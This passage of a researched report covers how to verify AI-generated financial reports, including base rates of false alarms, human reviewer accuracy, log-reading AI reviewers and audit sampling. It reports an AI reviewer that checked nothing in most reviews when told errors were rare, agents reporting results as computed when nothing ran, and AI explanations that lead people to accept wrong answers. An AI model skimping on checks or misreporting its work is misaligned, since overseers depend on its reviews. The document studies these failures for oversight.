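CoFiTCheck had 92.8% precision and 87.9% recall on share-offering prospectuses, which gives an F1 of 90.3%. Its F1 was 87.0% on auditor's reports and 90.8% on annual reports. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't get a high score by reporting every possible pair.

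It took 40.8 seconds per document on four graphics cards. Pang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken nearly 13 days without the first stage.

The 90% score measures how well CoFiTCheck matches figures, not how well it finds errors. Its recall is 87.9%, so it never compares about one real pair in eight and would miss any contradiction there. A prospectus in the collection has 973 real pairs on average, of which CoFiTCheck would find about 855. At a precision of 92.8%, it would also wrongly match about 66 pairs of unrelated figures. Unrelated figures usually differ, so a reviewer could get up to 66 false alarms from a prospectus with no contradictions.

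Even so, a less accurate system called AutoCheck, published in 2020, apparently cut auditing hours by 52% to 68%, according to Pang and colleagues. Its F1 was only 75.4% on auditor's reports and 81.3% on prospectuses. Three of CoFiTCheck's five developers also worked on AutoCheck, so this assessment isn't independent, and the hours saved don't show how many errors the system caught.

An earlier system, KPI-Check, matched figures in the text of German company reports to the balance sheet and income statement. Hillebrand, Deußer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports*, measured an F1 of 73.0% on 752 reports. They labelled the real pairs automatically by looking for equal amounts, so when two copies of a figure disagreed, the label was wrong. KPI-Check correctly matched some of these copies, including ones with rounding mistakes, but the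 scoring counted those matches as errors.

### How many alerts are real when errors are rare?

In an average prospectus, CoFiTCheck wrongly matches 66 of more than 23 million unrelated pairs, a false alarm rate of about 3 in a million. Yet these false matches make up 7.2% of the pairs it reports, because real pairs are so rare. Pang and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of reported pairs that are wrong, while Panda uses it for the share of correct statements that a checker flags. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both measure the same thing.

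The same thing happens with errors in reports. In Panda's sample, 59% of the statements had an error, but a company would hope for far fewer. Suppose it has 10,000 reports and 2% of them, or 200, contain an error. Here is what three of the tested models would produce at the measured rates, with a second row for Claude Sonnet 4 at the top of its confidence interval:

| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
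|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 200 | 9,339 | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 2,048 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false alarm rate of 8.2% | 158 | 804 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false alarm rate of 0% | 158 | 0 | 100% |

The rows for Claude Sonnet 4 use its detection rate of 79.0% on rounded errors. In the third row, it catches 79.0% of the 200 errors, which is 158, and wrongly flags 8.2% of the 9,800 correct reports, which is 804. Only 158 of its 962 alerts are real. The general formula is:

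share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of reports with an error, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Because p is small, the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. In the third row, raising d from 79% to 100% would increase the share of alerts that are real only from 16% to 20%, while halving f would raise it to 28%.

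For at least half the alerts to flag real errors, the false alarm rate would have to be no more than about 1.6%. Panda's 43 correct statements are too few to establish a rate that low. By the same statistical method, a checker would have to raise no false alarms on about 235 correct statements.

Asking a second model to confirm each alert helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Seven of Panda's models gave identical answers in all 105 cases, so any one of them would have confirmed every false alarm that another raised. Sending alerts to a person may still be worthwhile. If someone can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes, the 804 in the third row would take 67 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding 158 errors if some of them are serious.

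In the third row, the checker missed an error in 42 of the 9,038 reports it didn't flag. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance that an unflagged report is wrong is therefore about 0.5%, down from 2% before the check.

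## What do specific claims change for a human reviewer?

Alerts from a program or a judge model usually go to a person, and people miss errors too. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet mistakes, reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) that inspectors found 60% of errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the studies of this kind that he describes in *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people looked at every formula, so they didn't miss errors because they were skimming.

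Most of these experiments used planted errors, but people do no better with natural ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), each participant inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it contained any errors. In total, the participants found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises the study closest to finance, published by Galletta and colleagues in 1993. Participants again found 56% of the errors. Certified accountants found slightly more than business students, and experience with spreadsheets made no difference. Groups that check a spreadsheet together, cell by cell, catch about 80% of errors, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), but the process is exhausting and expensive.

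Checklists have a poor record in software inspection, where programmers read code or designs to find defects. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers with a checklist found 35% of the defects, while reviewers with no guidance found 43%. The same paper cites an experiment by Porter and Votta in which checklists did no better than unguided reading, and a third method, scenarios, did better than both. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may hurt with simple ones.

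A typical checklist names areas where faults often occur and leaves readers to decide how to look for them, while a scenario gives them a procedure for finding one type of fault. "Is revenue consistent?" is a weak checklist item, hardly more definite than "review this report". Checkable claims look more like scenarios, so Porter and Votta's result is encouraging, but none of these experiments tested claims with a reference and a tolerance.

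### Do reviewers agree more about small claims?

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Three people rated each of 120 summaries as a whole. Three people also judged every clause of the same summaries as supported or not, and each person's score for a summary was the average of those verdicts. The table shows the typical spread (standard deviation) of the three scores on a 100-point scale.

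| Summaries of | Whole summary rated at once | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. Reviewers' stray mistakes partly cancel across thirty verdicts, so the average would vary less than a single verdict even if people judged each clause no more consistently. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different reviewers. Even when reviewers agree, they can all be wrong. The more dependable benefit of clause-by-clause verdicts is that they show where the problem is.

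Reviewers also need to start from the same list of claims. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025), two people split three German administrative documents into facts. They followed detailed guidelines but still disagreed about how finely to split sentences and how much context to repeat. For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. If each reviewer of a financial report writes their own list, they may check different things without noticing. A shared list won't remove all disagreement. The two bankers who applied the same criteria for BankerToolBench gave the same verdict 84.6% of the time.

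### Links to the evidence

Much of the work in checking a figure is finding its source. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write basketball reports in which each number linked to a cell in the match statistics. Sixty people each checked four reports, two with links and two without. They took 20% less time with the links but were no better at finding errors.

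One reason may be that the researchers planted errors by replacing a link with one to a different cell whose value was within 2 of the original. The wrong number still matched the cell it pointed to, so a reviewer who hovered over it and compared only the digits would have missed the error. As with Solatorio's "verified" marks, the reviewer has to check the words around a number as well as the number.

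Highlighting passages in a long document helps less. In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues asked people to judge 50 story summaries with planted errors and 50 unaltered ones. People were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. Highlights saved time on the first five clauses of a summary, but by the later clauses reviewers knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves. A reviewer can't learn 15 ledger files the way they learn a story, so exact links probably help more there.

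### When explanations make people accept errors

An AI system can also give the reviewer an explanation of why its answer is right, which is faster to read than the source but riskier to rely on. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about articles on animal conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

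| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The difference barely shows in overall accuracy, which was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% for the three groups, too close to rule out chance. This is because someone who accepts nearly everything is right about nearly all the correct answers.

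The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes generated arguments against them. An explanation that gives arguments for and against an answer might do less harm. Participants who saw the explanations didn't trust them more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. They did trust the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, which is odd because it was the same AI for everyone.

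A verdict without an explanation can mislead people as well. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public assessed tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong and had no explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same questions.

Hiding the model's answer can make reviewers less accurate, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw an AI's suggestions with people who answered separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. Of those who saw suggestions, 61% adopted the AI's answer even when it was wrong. People who worked on separate parts didn't show this over-reliance. But they weren't measurably more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and they were 25 percentage points less accurate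 on the ones it got right.

Marks on a claim do help when they are correct. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, ran two experiments, each with 90 people who rated ten AI claims about visits to a shopping website. The scale ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong:

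| What people saw | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The claim and the program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The claim and the steps of the analysis | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without any supporting information, people rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the correct ones. The steps appear to have helped a lot, but the display also marked every wrong claim in red, along with the step that contradicted it, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a wrong claim that the checker had failed to mark.

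Automatic checkers can miss misleading claims. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) reports how people used a tool of the same name to check data-driven articles. The tool's automatic checker was right about 44 of 45 accurate claims but caught only 12 of 29 misleading ones. Participants, who could also examine the data themselves, caught 15.

None of the studies of AI output in this part covers finance, and most of the participants weren't specialists. Accountants might be better at resisting bad explanations, just as the tutors were slightly better than the public at resisting bad labels. Until someone tests that, a company should show reviewers the evidence first, and the model's verdict only after they record their own.

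### What to give to code, a model and a person

A reviewer who has to judge an accounting question shouldn't spend the morning adding columns. With specific claims, a company can send each one to whatever settles it best:

| Claim about the invented report | Who checks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The revenue lines, including Services, sum to 12,900 | Program | The rule is exact and a program applies it every time |
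| All 15 files on the finance department's list appear in the agent's log | Program | It only has to compare two lists of names |
| The website's price lists support the statement that delivery charges fell | Judge model | The evidence is text, and its wording varies |
| Technicians' wages for repair visits belong in cost of sales | Person | The answer depends on company policy and accounting rules |
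| The lower delivery charges caused Online revenue to rise | Person | Someone has to consider and rule out other causes |
| The error in operating profit matters to the bank | Person | The answer depends on the loan terms and on what the bank relies on |

A program needs an exact claim to check. The 2010 spreadsheet study also ran two commercial-style checking programs, which scan formulas for suspicious patterns, on the same 97 natural errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* calls the programs "almost useless", and they did best on the errors that people also found easiest. A pattern scanner has no record that Services should be in the total. A program that compares the log with the finance department's list needs no other information about the business, because a person has already specified what should be there.

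The judge model should return a verdict, the passage it relied on, and the passage's location. A program can then check that the passage is in the source, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. The model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and a person should repeat that judgement for the claims that matter most.

In *AI Output*, Hom (2026) describes how she reviews AI output as an internal auditor. She opens every source the AI cites, recalculates any number that will go into a decision or a report, and asks the AI what it assumed and what it is unsure about. A program could do the recalculating, but asking about assumptions is a good use of her time. If the AI replied that it had dated sales by invoice, for example, she would know which company rule to look up, though not whether the AI had applied it correctly.

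### A reviewer that reads the record

An agent's finished report leaves out most of what the agent did. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much access to the rest helps reviewers find errors. They planted errors in an AI-written paper about protein mutations and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four, who also had the saved record of the research and an AI agent that could answer questions about it, found an average of 3.50 each.

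Eight people is a very small sample, and the experiment can't separate the value of the record from the value of the agent. A second test by Queen and colleagues isolates the record better. They falsified 25 of 50 claims and asked an AI auditor to identify the falsified ones. The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report.

Claude Science, Anthropic's AI system for research, has a built-in reviewer. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it checks the claims in Claude's recent responses against the plan the user approved, the saved files and the log of what ran. It can flag a result that Claude reported as computed when nothing ran, a value that contradicts its file, or a citation that doesn't support the text. It doesn't rerun any analysis or judge whether the method was right for the question.

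The reviewer reads the log instead of relying on Claude's own account of its work, which is an advantage over asking Claude whether it has finished. But the reviewer may share Claude's misunderstandings. Anthropic calls the re-reading independent but doesn't name the model that does it. If that model is also Claude, it may misread an ambiguous ledger heading in the same way.

The record also covers only what happened, so the reviewer would have no reason to flag the missing Services ledger if the approved plan had left it out too. Users can add their own criteria, and a company could add one based on the finance department's list.

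Finally, Claude itself responds to the findings, by correcting the work or explaining why a finding doesn't apply. The user can see each finding with its evidence, but the process doesn't require anyone to look at them. For claims that matter, a person should decide whether Claude's explanation is good enough.

An AI reviewer can also check too little when told that errors are rare. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, using real financial data but no human participants. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In one set of 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the correct rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews,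 and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

Given the numbers in its instructions, the reviewer's choice to skip the lookups made sense. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, while a 3% chance of losing 10 hours means an average loss of 18 minutes. Warning it not to trust the 3% didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing. Yet across these tests, whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. A company can avoid the problem by requiring a lookup for every claim on the list, so that the reviewer never decides how much to check.

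### When there are too many claims to check

A program can check every sum in a long report, but a person may not have time to check 400 claims about sources and accounting treatment. They can check a random sample instead. If a share p of the claims is wrong, one randomly chosen claim passes with probability 1 − p, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% are wrong, the chance that every claim passes is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.10%, for a sample of 58 and 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, for a sample of 59.

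So if 5% or more of the claims were wrong, a reviewer would see 59 passes out of 59 less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. To rule out other error rates, the reviewer needs the smallest whole number n that is at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p:

| Error rate to rule out | Claims that must all pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
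| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula is slightly cautious for a short report, where 59 claims are a large share of the total. Lijo uses the same rule to calculate how many clean drafts a company needs to see before it can stop reviewing an agent's work. That use is riskier because it assumes future drafts will resemble the reviewed ones, and an update to the model could change its error rate.

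The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim they look at. If they recognise only 60%, the average in Panko's nine experiments, 59 passes rule out only error rates above about 8.3%, rather than 5%. The reviewer must also choose the claims at random, not take the first 59 or the easiest, and "cannot determine" doesn't count as a pass. If one claim fails, the reviewer can't simply replace it with another. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 claims from the start. It is usually more useful to find out why the claim failed and then check every claim that could have the same fault.

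Checking a random sample of claims works better for estimating overall quality than for finding a rare mistake. When Krishna and colleagues used only a random half of the clause verdicts, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking based on all of them, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. But they warn that a partial check may miss the problems in a summary with very few errors.

In financial reports, one error can outweigh all the others. Suppose a sales ledger lists 2,000 invoices totaling $2.6 million, all correct except for a $24,000 invoice recorded as $240,000. That error overstates revenue by $216,000, or 8% of the recorded total. A random sample of 59 invoices has a 97% chance of missing it. If it does, the reviewer will correctly conclude that fewer than 5% of the invoices are wrong, but this is of little use because it doesn't show how far off the revenue is.

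Auditors deal with this by sampling dollars instead of invoices, a method called monetary-unit sampling. They treat the ledger as a row of 2.6 million dollars, pick a random starting point, select every 44,068th dollar (2.6 million divided by 59), and check the whole invoice each selected dollar belongs to. An invoice for $4,400 has about a 10% chance of selection. Any invoice for $44,068 or more is certain to be selected, including the one for $240,000.

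The method often misses amounts that are recorded too low. A $240,000 invoice recorded as $2,400 would have about a 5% chance of being selected, and an unrecorded invoice would have none. To find these errors, the reviewer has to trace from delivery notes or bank receipts. Some important claims, such as whether the company met its loan terms, also have no dollar amount. The reviewer should check every claim where a single error would be serious and sample only from the rest.

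Readers should be able to see how much of the checking was done by sampling. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, warns that a "verified" label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory. It recommends recording who checked what, and when. For a report with 400 claims, that record might show that a program confirmed 250 and an accountant checked the 30 most serious, plus a random 59 of the remaining 120.
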